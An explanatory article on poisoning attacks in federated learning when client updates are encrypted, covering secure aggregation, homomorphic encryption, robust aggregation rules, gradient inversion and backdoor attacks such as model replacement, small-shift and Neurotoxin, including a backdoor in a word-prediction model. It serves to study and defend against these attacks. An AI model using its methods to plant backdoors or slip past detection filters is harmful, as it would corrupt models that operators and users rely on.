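# Encrypted model poisoning in privacy-preserving federated learning

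## What do clients send in federated learning, and why is it encrypted?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each owner's machine, called a client, trains a copy of the model on local data and sends a central server only an update, which is a vector of numbers that describes how the model should change. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and begins another round.

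An update can reveal some of the data it was computed from. Many systems therefore encrypt updates, mask them with random numbers or split them into pieces, so that the server can compute the total without reading any individual update. This protection also helps an attacker who controls a client, because nobody can inspect an update designed to damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it (model poisoning). The 2022 paper that introduced the ShieldFL defence named this problem encrypted model poisoning.

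### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term federated learning and introduced its most common averaging algorithm, still in use today, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where typed text and photos would make good training data but users may not want to upload them.

A round starts when the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, a long list of parameters w. Client k holds nₖ training examples. It computes the gradient of the model's error on those examples, which says how the error changes as each parameter changes, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It can take one step or many. The client then returns its own version of the model, wₖ, and the server forms an average in which clients with more data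 count for more:

new w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ, with n = Σₖ nₖ

Take a model with a single parameter, now at 1.0. A client with 100 examples moves it to 1.4, and a client with 300 examples moves it to 0.8. The new value is 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.95. The clients could just as well send the changes, +0.4 and −0.2, and the server would add their weighted average, −0.05, to the old value. If each client takes only one step, it can send the bare gradient gₖ, and the server computes

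new w = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

where η is the step size. The result is the same. McMahan and colleagues called the one-step version FedSGD and the many-step version FedAvg, and in their experiments FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. They also stressed that clients' data are non-IID, meaning that their distributions differ: people type different things, so honest updates differ too.

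Both formulas use only a weighted sum of the updates, so the server can train the model without seeing any individual update. Every protection described below relies on this.

### What an update can reveal

McMahan and colleagues expected an update to hold much less information than the data it came from, but they noted an exception. If a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

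A single neuron shows why gradients leak training data. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result on if it is positive. Write x for the input and δ for the change in the model's error per unit change in the neuron's output. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu et al., 2026) gives the gradient as δ · x for the weights and δ for the bias, so dividing the first by the second returns x. Suppose a hospital trains on one patient aged 70 with 3 earlier admissions, and δ is 0.2. The update contains (14, 0.6) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, and dividing gives (70, 3). If a second patient, aged 50 with 1 admission, activates the same neuron with the same δ, dividing gives (60, 2), which matches neither patient. Larger batches mix records in this way, and much of the research on attacks is about separating them.

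For deeper networks, the attacker can instead search for an example that produces the client's gradient. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start with a random input x′ and a random label y′ and compute the gradient ∇W′ that this example would produce. They then adjust x′ and y′ step by step to shrink the distance ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖² to the gradient ∇W that the client sent. When the two gradients agree, the example looks like the client's real one. This attack, called gradient inversion, recovered photographs of faces with few visible errors. With the language model BERT, it recovered three sentences from a conference website almost word for word within 30 steps. The test conditions made the attack easier, since the networks had random, untrained weights. For images, Zhu and colleagues also used a smoother activation function and removed the strides (the jumps by which a network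 shrinks an image), because the search needs second derivatives.

They also tried to stop the leak by adding noise to the gradients. A variance of 0.001 was too small to prevent it, and a variance of 0.01 prevented it but cut accuracy on the image benchmark CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 45.3%. Setting more than a fifth of the gradient's entries to zero worked better, at least against this attack. The loss of accuracy from noise is one reason designers turned to cryptography, which leaves the sum exact or nearly so.

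Later inversion attacks handle larger batches, combine information from several rounds and extend to language models, according to the review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). But *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents a stronger attack, acknowledges that it is "poorly understood when such attacks pose a realistic threat".

The most careful negative result comes from Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), who tested attacks on five modern ImageNet classifiers in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. Each update came from a single image, and the attacker knew the correct label. The attack recovered recognisable partial structure from only one classifier, Swin-T, and produced almost pure noise for two others. It also failed on three object detectors when clients trained them in the ordinary way. Whether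 a ResNet18 network leaked images depended on whether normalisation came before or after the convolution. Valadi and colleagues, five of whom work at the Swedish firm Scaleout Systems, conclude that inversion "appears improbable" for modern image models if the server follows the protocol and the attacker has no model of what the client's data look like. They leave the question open for other kinds of data.

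Diana and colleagues drop the first of those limits and work with tabular data. Before sending out the model, their server sets the first layer's neurons so that their activation boundaries cut the input space into parallel slices. An algebraic test on the returned gradients certifies when a slice contains exactly one record, which the server then recovers exactly, even from large batches. The attack assumes that clients accept whatever parameters they receive and take a single gradient step on all their data. Valadi and colleagues argue that clients can detect this type of attack by inspecting the model. The danger is therefore small when the server follows the protocol and trains a modern image model, but much larger when it tampers with a model trained on tabular records.

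Institutions have to decide whether sharing model weights is safe before researchers settle the question. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended.

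### Two kinds of mistrust

Data owners and whoever runs the server have reason to mistrust each other. The usual assumption is a semi-honest server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. The server's operator can't observe what happens on the clients' machines, and a Byzantine client may send anything, alone or in coordination with others. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, survey both threats and point out that a single compromised participant can move a plain average to any value.

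If ten clients have equal weight and nine send the value 1, the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59, because (9 − 59) / 10 = −5. A server that could read the ten values would notice the −59, and defences that inspect updates rely on this. Clients encrypt their updates because they don't trust the server to read them, but encryption also prevents the server from inspecting them.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

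Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without learning any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential version that uses random masks that cancel when the updates are summed. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the random mask 380, clients 1 and 3 on 910, and clients 2 and 3 on 150. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its value and the other client subtracts it.

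- Client 1 sends 4 + 380 + 910 = 1,294, which wraps to 294.
- Client 2 sends 7 − 380 + 150 = −223, which wraps to 777.
- Client 3 sends 2 − 910 − 150 = −1,058, which wraps to 942.

The server adds 294, 777 and 942, gets 2,013, and wraps that to 13, the true sum. For client u with value xᵤ, and with arithmetic that wraps round at R, the general rule is

yᵤ = xᵤ + Σ sᵤᵥ (over all v > u) − Σ sᵥᵤ (over all v < u), mod R

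A real update has up to millions of entries, and exchanging a mask of that length with every other client would use too much bandwidth. Each pair of clients instead agrees on a short seed through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which derives a common secret from messages that others may read. Both clients then expand the seed into the same long mask.

If a client's phone loses its connection midway, the masks it shares with other clients remain uncancelled in their messages. To prepare for this, each client first splits its secret key among the others with Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest case, the secret is the height of a straight line at x = 0. For the secret 7 and the line 7 + 3x, three clients receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find 7, while one alone learns nothing if the slope is random and the arithmetic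 is modular. With curves of higher degree, the number of clients needed can be set to any threshold t. If a client drops out, t of the remaining clients can give the server enough shares to rebuild the missing client's key and remove the leftover masks.

Rebuilding a client's masks creates a risk if the client was only slow, because the server can remove them from its late message and read the update. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second mask, which each client generates alone and also splits into shares. For any given client, the others release either the shares that remove the pairwise masks or the shares that remove the second mask, never both.

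The protocol adds little traffic, but dropouts slow the server considerably. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries each, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without encryption. With 500 clients and 100,000 entries each, the server needed about 2 seconds when no clients dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, even if the server colludes with some clients, as long as there are fewer than t of them. The server still sees the sum of the updates, and a dishonest server can exploit that. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the genuine model to one target client and a doctored model to all the others. The doctored model makes the other clients' gradients zero, so the sum is the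 target's own gradient, even though the masks work correctly. Secure aggregation therefore protects clients much less if the server can send them different models unnoticed.

The masks also provide no check on the values they hide. If client 3 in the example sends 200 instead of 2, its masked message is 140 instead of 942. Both messages look random, and the server gets a total of 211 without being able to tell which client caused it. *SAFELearning* (2021) states that secure aggregation "allows the attacker to submit any erroneous parameters". Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017. They expected to notice wildly wrong totals and rerun the round, but warned that a client could double its real values without being detected. They suggested that zero-knowledge proofs that inputs lie in the correct range might help, but one such proof would have required more resources at the time than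 their entire protocol.

### Adding numbers under encryption

Homomorphic encryption reaches the sum by a different route. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a number, anyone can compute on the ciphertexts, and only the holder of the secret key can decrypt the result. The scheme that Pascal Paillier published in 1999 supports addition. Its secret is a pair of large primes, and their product n is public. To encrypt a whole number m, a client picks a random r and computes

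c = (1 + n)ᵐ · rⁿ mod n²

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents on (1 + n), and so adds the hidden numbers. With the primes 5 and 7, n is 35 and n² is 1,225. One client encrypts 3 with r = 2 and gets 683. Another encrypts 4 with r = 3 and gets 1,062. The server multiplies 683 by 1,062, divides by 1,225 and keeps the remainder, 146. It passes this on to whoever knows the primes, who decrypts it to 7. The server can also multiply a hidden number by a known one, by raising the ciphertext to the power of the known number, but it can't multiply two hidden numbers.

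CKKS, a newer scheme, can multiply encrypted values as well as add them, and it packs a whole vector into one ciphertext, but its results are approximate. In a simplified example that leaves out the encryption itself, one client has the vector (1.25, −0.50) and another has (0.75, 2.00). CKKS scales the numbers up, here by 1,000, and encryption adds a little random noise, so the ciphertexts might hold (1,251, −502) and (752, 2,001). Their sum, scaled back down, is (2.003, 1.499) instead of (2.000, 1.500). Their inner product, found by multiplying entry by entry and adding the products, is −0.0638 instead of −0.0625. Defences that compare the directions of two updates need inner products, so many of them use CKKS.

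Noise grows with each operation, especially multiplication, and ciphertexts are much larger than the numbers they encrypt. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026) identify these as the two main obstacles to practical use.

Homomorphic encryption hides an update only from those without the secret key. A server with the key could decrypt each update on arrival. If all clients share one key instead, a client that intercepts another's message can read it. Costa and colleagues found this weakness in earlier systems and fixed it by adding another layer of protection to each message. Other designs give the key to a second server or divide it among several parties.

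The scheme encrypts any number within its range. In the Paillier example, a client could have encrypted 30 instead of 4, and the server would still have multiplied the ciphertexts.

### Splitting values between servers

Additive secret sharing needs no key. A client splits its value into random pieces that add up to it and sends each piece to a different server. In an example where sums wrap around at 101, one client splits 7 into 45 and 63, which add up to 108 and wrap to 7. Another splits 5 into 90 and 16. Server A adds its pieces, 45 and 90, and gets 34 after wrapping. Server B adds 63 and 16 and gets 79. When the servers publish 34 and 79, anyone can add them and wrap the result to get 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

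Each server holds only a random number, so neither can learn the values by itself. The values stay hidden only if the servers are non-colluding, meaning they never pool their pieces. Adding hidden values takes almost no extra work because each server can do its part alone. To multiply two hidden values, the servers have to exchange messages, and the rounds of communication add up.

Like masks, shares hide every value equally well. A share equal to 90 is just as likely if the client's value is 5 as if it is 88, so a server that receives it can't tell a modest update from an extreme one.

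### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. The Pedersen commitment, a common type, multiplies powers of two public numbers. Take 2 and 3, and keep only remainders after division by 23. To commit to the value 5, a client picks a random number, say 4, and publishes 2⁵ · 3⁴, which leaves 16. This doesn't reveal the 5, because 2¹ · 3¹⁰ also leaves 16, so the value could equally be 1. The client can't use this ambiguity to change its value later as long as it doesn't know which power of 2 leaves 3. Anyone can find that power by trial in this small example, but nobody knows how to find it at the sizes used in practice. Pedersen commitments can also be combined like Paillier ciphertexts, since the product of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their values.

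A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing a verifier that a hidden value meets some condition without revealing anything else about it. Suppose the server accepts only values from 0 to 7. The client writes 5 in binary as 101 and commits to each digit separately, which gives the commitments 6, 9 and 4. The digits have place values of 4, 2 and 1, so the server computes 6⁴ · 9² · 4. The remainder is 16, which matches the client's commitment to the whole value and shows that the digits rebuild it.

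The client still has to prove that each digit is a 0 or a 1. A commitment to 0 is a power of 3, and a commitment to 1 is twice a power of 3. The second digit's commitment, 9, is 3². To prove that it knows the exponent without disclosing it, the client picks a random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 3⁴, which is 12. The server replies with a random challenge, say 3. The client then sends 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, and the server checks that 3¹⁰ and 12 · 9³ leave the same remainder, which is 8 here. The random 4 hides the exponent 2, and a client that did not know the exponent could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. A standard extension of this exchange proves that a commitment is either a power of 3 or twice a power of 3 without revealing which, so the digit stays hidden.

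The proof shows that the value lies between 0 and 7, but not that the client's data produced a 5. The server never sees the data, and a client that trained on deliberately false labels or made up the number would pass the same proof.

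## Why do defences that inspect updates stop working once the updates are encrypted?

Most defences against Byzantine clients are designed for servers that can read every update. These plaintext defences remove or give less weight to updates that are unusually long, point in an unusual direction or lie far from the others.

Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and a malicious one sends −20. The sum is −16 and the mean is −3.2. A server that simply averages the updates therefore moves the parameter in the wrong direction, more than three times as far as the honest clients alone would have moved it. A server that can read the five updates can prevent this in several ways.

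### What each defence reads

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for a parameter and keeps the middle one, which is 1.0 here. For the trimmed mean, it drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes −20 and 1.1 and leaves an average of 0.97. Both rules need the clients' values sorted for every parameter in the model.

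Krum compares whole updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed it for n clients of which at most f are Byzantine. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates and gives each update gᵢ the score

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates gⱼ closest to gᵢ

Krum then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With n = 5 and f = 1, only the two nearest neighbours count towards each score. Each update of 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while the update of −20 scores 436.81 + 441 = 877.81, so Krum selects 1.0. The proof that Krum works assumes that n is greater than 2f + 2 and that honest updates differ little compared with the length of the true gradient.

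Krum ignores distant updates because two colluding clients could otherwise exploit them. Suppose five honest clients send 1, one attacker sends −35 and another sends −5, the mean of all seven values. If the server added up each update's squared distances to all the others and chose the update with the lowest total, it would choose −5, which scores 1,080, while each honest update scores 1,332. When Krum is set to tolerate two attackers (f = 2), it counts only the three nearest neighbours, so the honest updates score 0 and −5 scores 108.

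Norm clipping needs only the length of each update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, set a maximum length M and divided each update Δ by max(1, ‖Δ‖/M), which shortens long updates and leaves the others unchanged. With M = 2, the −20 becomes −2 and the mean rises from −3.2 to 0.4. The attacker still slows training but can't reverse it. Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits, with one attacker among the 30 clients in each round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, and a limit of 3 countered the backdoor while barely affecting the model's main task.

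In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small, clean dataset, often of 100 examples or fewer, and in each round computes its own reference update g₀ from it. The server gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score equal to its cosine similarity to g₀, or zero if the similarity is negative. It then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores.

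Suppose a model has two parameters and the server update is (3, 4), which has length 5. An honest client sends (4, 3) and gets a score of 24/25 = 0.96. An attacker sends (50, 0) and gets 150/250 = 0.6, but rescaling reduces its update to (5, 0). The weighted average is about (4.4, 1.8), whereas a plain average would be (27, 1.5). Cao and colleagues state that this method assumes the server has full access to every client's update.

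Other defences need access to each individual update so they can test it on clean data and reject it if it makes the model worse. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider this more reliable than measuring distances, although it needs suitable test data.

### What the server can conclude from the sum

Under secure aggregation, the server in the five-client example receives only the sum of the updates, −16. Five updates of −3.2 would give the same sum. The median of the real updates is 1.0, but the median of the five equal ones is −3.2, so the server can't calculate the median from the sum alone. It can't run Krum from the sum either, because Krum would select 1.0 in the first case and −3.2 in the second.

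An attacker can hide a malicious update without breaking any cryptography, because the masks that every client applies hide malicious updates as well as honest ones. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) assumed in their analysis that all users follow the protocol, and considered only a server that might misbehave.

The earlier example with ten clients follows a general rule. In a plain average of n updates, each client moves the result by its own update divided by n, with no upper limit. To bring the average to any target U, it sends

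n · U − (the sum of the other updates)

In the example, 5 × (−3.2) − 4.0 = −20. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same holds for every weighted sum whose weights are all non-zero. The attacker must know the other updates to use the exact formula, but still gets close to its target by estimating their sum. If there are more honest clients, the attacker only has to send a larger number.

Weighting updates by dataset size makes the problem worse, because clients report their own dataset sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that the server cannot effectively check these figures, so a client can exaggerate its weight as well as its update.

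Secure aggregation does limit how large an entry can be, because its arithmetic wraps round at a number R, but R has to be large enough to hold the sum of all honest updates. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit entries, an honest entry is at most 65,535, and the sum can reach 1,024 times that. A malicious client can use this whole range for its own entry, making it up to 1,024 times as large as the largest honest entry, and its masked message will be the same size as an honest client's.

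Yin and colleagues calculated how much a server gains by reading the updates. They assumed that m clients each hold N examples from the same distribution, that a fraction α of the clients are Byzantine, and that the error has a single bowl-shaped minimum. No method can then guarantee an error much below

α/√N + 1/√(N · m)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The second term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the first is the unavoidable damage from the attackers. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and 10% of clients Byzantine, both terms equal 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the error. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. With a plain average, a single attacker can make the error as large as it wants.

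### Nobody can trace the damage

A server that expects a sum of about 5 may notice that −16 is wrong and rerun the round. It can't exclude the attacker, though, because the total would be the same if any of the other four clients had sent the −20.

The server could look for the attacker by repeating the aggregation five times, leaving out a different client each time. If the clients resend the same values, the sum without the attacker is 4.0, and the difference from −16 exposes the attacker's −20. But the sum without the first honest client is −16.9, which reveals that client's 0.9 in the same way. The five sums that identify the attacker therefore also disclose every honest update. A defence has to trade off hiding updates against comparing them.

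### How the problem got its name

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) presented a backdoor attack that a single client can carry out by enlarging its update. They noted that secure aggregation "makes our attack easier", because the server can neither detect an abnormal update nor trace it to a participant. Detection would have to be built into the aggregation protocol itself, and they called doing so securely and efficiently a difficult open problem. Sun and colleagues made the same observation a year later. They added that norm clipping could work with secure aggregation if clients proved that their updates were short enough, but that efficient proofs of this kind were still a research topic.

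*SAFELearning*, which compares the totals of randomly formed groups of clients, claimed in 2021 to be among the first systems to detect poisoning in encrypted updates. *ShieldFL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2022) coined the term "encrypted model poisoning" for harmful gradients that get past plaintext defences because they are encrypted. Its defence measures the cosine similarity of encrypted gradients. In 2024, *Dual Defense* still described secure aggregation as making poisoning easier, and criticised existing remedies for relying on two non-colluding servers or on three-party computation that scales poorly.

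Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that plaintext defences would have stopped their attack anyway. Honest updates vary widely when data are non-IID, and an attacker who knows the filter can train a harmful update to stay within that variation. Robust aggregation rules can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In their experiments, a word-prediction model reached 16.2% accuracy with median-based aggregation, compared with 19.3% with averaging.

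Inspection did better in other tests, including those of clipping by Sun and colleagues. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust kept the error rate on handwritten digits at 4% when 60% of clients were malicious, the same rate as plain averaging without an attack. Encryption therefore removes a useful but far from complete protection.

### Why the server can't simply filter the ciphertexts

Pairwise masks prevent the server from computing the filter's scores on the protected updates. In the three-client masking example above, clients 1 and 3 held the values 4 and 2, but their masked messages were 294 and 942. The distance between the messages depends on the random masks, so the server can't use it to infer the distance between the values.

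Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing allow calculations on individual updates, but some operations are far slower than others. Krum subtracts one hidden update from another, which is fast, and then squares the differences. Squaring means multiplying hidden numbers, which is impossible with Paillier encryption and slow with CKKS or secret shares. FLTrust takes the inner product of a hidden update and a vector the server knows, which is only a weighted sum and so is fast to compute. But it also uses the update's length, which requires squaring.

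Comparisons are harder still, because neither server can learn the order of two values alone. In the secret-sharing example above, one client split 7 into 45 and 63, and another split 5 into 90 and 16. The first client's piece is the smaller one on Server A (45 against 90) but the larger one on Server B (63 against 16). *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang et al., 2025) uses a two-server toolkit that can compare values only after converting them into bit-by-bit formats. Every comparison then requires messages between the servers, as multiplication does.

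The following table gives rough counts of the computationally demanding operations for 32 clients and a model with one million parameters. It covers only computing the scores or sorting the values. Sorting must use a fixed sequence of comparisons, because choosing comparisons based on earlier results would reveal those results. A standard sequence for 32 values has 191 comparisons.

| Rule | Multiplications of hidden numbers | Comparisons of hidden numbers |
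|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none | none |
| Norm clipping | 32 million | 32 |
| FLTrust | 32 million | 32 |
| Krum | 496 million | about 6,000 |
| Median or trimmed mean | none | 191 million |

Krum's figure is high because 32 clients form 496 pairs, and each pair requires a million squaring operations. The median avoids multiplication but requires sorting the clients' values a million times. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier private systems implemented distance-based rules rather than medians because of the overhead of comparisons.

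In plaintext, the choice of rule affects running time much less. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on handwritten digits that took about 50 seconds with the median and 62 with Krum. Zhang and colleagues report that a private version of FLAME, another distance-based filter, needed 14,840 seconds of server time, or about four hours, for one round with 32 clients and the image model ResNet-18. The two experiments used different tasks, and Zhang and colleagues were presenting a faster alternative to private FLAME that compares shortened versions of the updates. Still, training often takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, so four hours per round is impractical.

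Even with faster computation, a system's designers would still have to decide how much the server may learn from the scores. Suppose the server obtained all the pairwise distances in the five-client example along with the sum of −16. Only two sets of values would fit, the true ones and their mirror image around the mean, in which the honest clients would have sent about −7.4 and the attacker 13.6. A server that knew roughly what honest updates look like could pick the right set. With millions of parameters, many more sets of updates would fit the distances, but the distances would still show which clients' updates resemble each other, and so hint at which clients have similar data.

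Even FLTrust, which gives each client only one score per round, can leak private data to a dishonest server. The server chooses the reference vector, so it could replace its own update with a vector that is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. The cosine similarity is then the client's entry in that position divided by the Euclidean length of the client's update. In a text model, as noted earlier, a single non-zero entry can reveal that the user typed a particular word.

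Some aggregation rules reveal an update even if every score stays secret. Krum's result is one client's complete update, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that others could partly reconstruct that client's training data from it. With an odd number of clients, the median also reveals one client's exact value for each parameter, but the values can come from different clients, and the result doesn't show which.

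## What can a malicious client do, and how much damage follows?

Poisoning attacks differ in their goal, whether the attacker alters a client's data or its update, what the attacker knows, how many clients it controls, and whether those clients cooperate. Researchers disagree most about the number of clients. Many published attacks need at least a fifth of all clients, which may be impractical when the clients are a billion phones, but one backdoor attack worked with eight of 83,293 clients.

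### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of inputs. Even a small loss can be useful to the attacker. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, so a competitor could cause that loss unnoticed.

A targeted attack makes the model misclassify only inputs that the attacker picked in advance, such as ten particular images. A backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a feature called the trigger. The trigger can be artificial, such as a pattern of pixels that the attacker has to add to each input, or semantic, meaning a feature that already occurs in ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used semantic triggers to make an image model label cars with racing stripes as birds and a word-prediction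 model finish "buy new phone from" with "Google". A backdoored model handles other inputs normally, so testing it on ordinary data doesn't expose the backdoor.

### Altering the data or the update

In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data, for example by relabelling photographs, and the client's software then computes the update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and can send any vector as the update.

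Shejwalkar and colleagues use the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers, to show why model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning. The function's gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1. An attacker who supplies false data can only switch the gradient between these two values, while one who writes the update directly can submit any number, such as 50.

Data poisoning is easier than model poisoning because it only requires feeding false data to an app, while model poisoning on a phone requires getting past the operating system's protections. But an attacker in full control of a client can adapt in every round, while a data poisoner usually acts once, before training begins. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers that send honest updates in some rounds to earn a higher trust score from the server's defence, so the share of malicious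 updates keeps changing.

Encryption doesn't hinder data poisoning, because the client's software correctly computes an update from the poisoned data and correctly encrypts it. It also lets a malicious client corrupt the total by sending a malformed ciphertext or inconsistent shares.

### What the attacker knows and who helps

An attacker who controls a client's software can read the current model's parameters. An attacker who only changes the data can't.

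Some attacks also require the other clients' updates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider this impractical even without encryption, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest client and might miss the deadline for its own update. But an attacker that controls several clients can estimate the others' updates by computing honest updates from its own clients' real data. Knowing the server's defence rule also helps, because some attacks target a particular rule, though others work without this knowledge.

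*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied model poisoning by a single client acting alone. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, when client updates were combined by plain averaging, this attack made the model misclassify one chosen example with 100% success. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the attacker must take part in every round to maintain the effect.

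Colluding clients can pool their data and agree on a common update. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an intermediate case in which the same malware infects many devices and gives them a shared goal, but the devices exchange nothing during training. A client can also collude with a server. For instance, if a defence shows a server each update's score, a colluding client could use the scores to adjust its next update.

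### The attacks that researchers test

The constraint in the table below is the condition that an update must meet for the attack to work or to go unnoticed.

| Attack | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Teach the model false labels | The update must result from normal training on the altered data |
| Random noise | Disrupt training with a meaningless update | None |
| Sign reversal | Push the model in the opposite direction to honest training | None |
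| Scaled update | Make the average equal a model of the attacker's choice | The update must outweigh all the others |
| Small shift | Bias the result slightly in every round | The update must stay within the normal spread of honest updates |
| Attack on a known rule | Do the most damage that the rule allows | The rule must accept the update |
| Attack on an unknown rule | Move the result as far as possible from the honest average | The update must be no more of an outlier than honest updates are |

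Sign reversal without scaling is fairly weak when the server averages updates. If eight of ten clients send 1 and two send −1, the average is 0.6, so training slows but continues in the right direction. An attacker can overcome this limit by scaling its update. In model replacement, the backdoor attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker scales its update so that the average becomes a model it has trained to contain the backdoor and still do the main task well.

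*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) introduced the small-shift attack. If five honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and two attackers both send 0.6, the median falls from 1.0 to 0.8. A filter can't reject 0.6 without also rejecting an honest client, and the attackers can repeat the shift in every round.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes how later attacks turned this idea into an optimisation problem. Fang and colleagues (2020) designed attacks on specific aggregation rules. Their attack on Krum looks for an update that points the wrong way but that Krum will still select. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses assumes one.

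Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) searched for the largest deviation that an aggregation rule would accept, and also designed two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, that don't depend on the rule. In Min-Max, the malicious update's distance from any honest update can't exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. Min-Sum similarly limits the malicious update's total squared distance from the honest updates. Both attacks allow larger deviations when clients' data are non-IID, because honest updates then lie farther apart.

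Two further attacks exploit gaps in what defences guarantee. Inner product manipulation tries to make the aggregate point away from the true gradient. Many aggregation rules allow this because they only limit the distance between the two. If the true gradient is 1 and a rule guarantees a result within 1.5 of it, the result can still be −0.5. In the mimic attack, malicious clients copy one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. No filter can identify the copies as false because they are identical to an honest update.

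Several backdoor attacks aim to escape detection or to last longer:

- The constrain-and-scale method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues penalises the malicious model during training for looking unusual to the server's detector.
- A distributed backdoor splits the trigger into parts, and each malicious client teaches the model one of them.
- An edge-case backdoor uses rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have, so their training doesn't correct it.
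- Neurotoxin places the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change, so that it persists for longer.

### What encryption changes for the attacker

The small-shift and optimised attacks are weaker than they could be because they have to get past a filter. If the server can't read individual updates and has no other way to check them, the attacker can instead send noise, a reversed update or a heavily scaled one. The operator may still notice a ruined model, but will see little sign of a scaled backdoor that leaves the main task intact.

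Plaintext filters don't always stop crude attacks either. In a benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, random noise reduced accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 50.3%, averaged over all the aggregation rules tested, while small shifts reduced it only to 70.1%. They attribute the small shifts' weak effect to a strength setting that needed manual adjustment.

Encryption can also hide other clients' updates from the attacker, but the attacker still learns their average. With five clients and a plain average, a change of 1.0 in a parameter means that the updates added up to 5.0. A client that sent 1.0 knows that the other four sent 4.0 in total. It doesn't know how widely their updates varied, but it doesn't need to if there is no filter.

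The spread matters again once designers add a filter that works on encrypted updates, but the attacker can estimate it from the data on its own clients. The XFED attack needs even less information. Each malicious client uses only its own data and the sequence of global models it has received, so encrypting the other clients' updates would not hide anything the attack uses. Mouri and colleagues report that, in tests on six datasets, XFED got past eight plaintext defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

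### Measured damage to a plain average

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their backdoor on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 image model and 100 clients, of which the server randomly selected ten per round. When one malicious client took part in one round, accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task didn't suffer. Poisoned data alone failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because no honest client had images with the trigger. With similar images among the honest data, the model lost the backdoor sooner.

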